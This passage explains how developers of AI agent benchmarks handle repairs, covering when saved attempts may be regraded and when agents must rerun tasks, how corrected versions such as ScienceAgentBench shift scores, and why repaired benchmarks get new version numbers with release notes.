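If only the grader or the stored answer has changed, the designer can regrade saved attempts, as long as the harness saved the final states or enough information to rebuild them. If the instruction, tools or data have changed, the agents have to try the task again, because the change might affect what they do.

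Repairing a benchmark can raise or lower scores. In the corrected ScienceAgentBench, most of the published scores rose, but one version of Qwen3-8B with additional training fell from 43.1% to 41.2% on one measure. A repair suggested by a language model needs a person's approval, as Tu and colleagues recommend, because it can change what counts as a correct answer.

The developers should give the repaired benchmark a new version number, as Terminal-Bench's developers did with version 2.1 in May 2026. The release notes should list each changed task, the reason for the change, and the old and new scores of every agent the developers regraded or reran. Old scores should stay available under the old version number, so that nobody mistakes a change in the tasks for progress by the agents.
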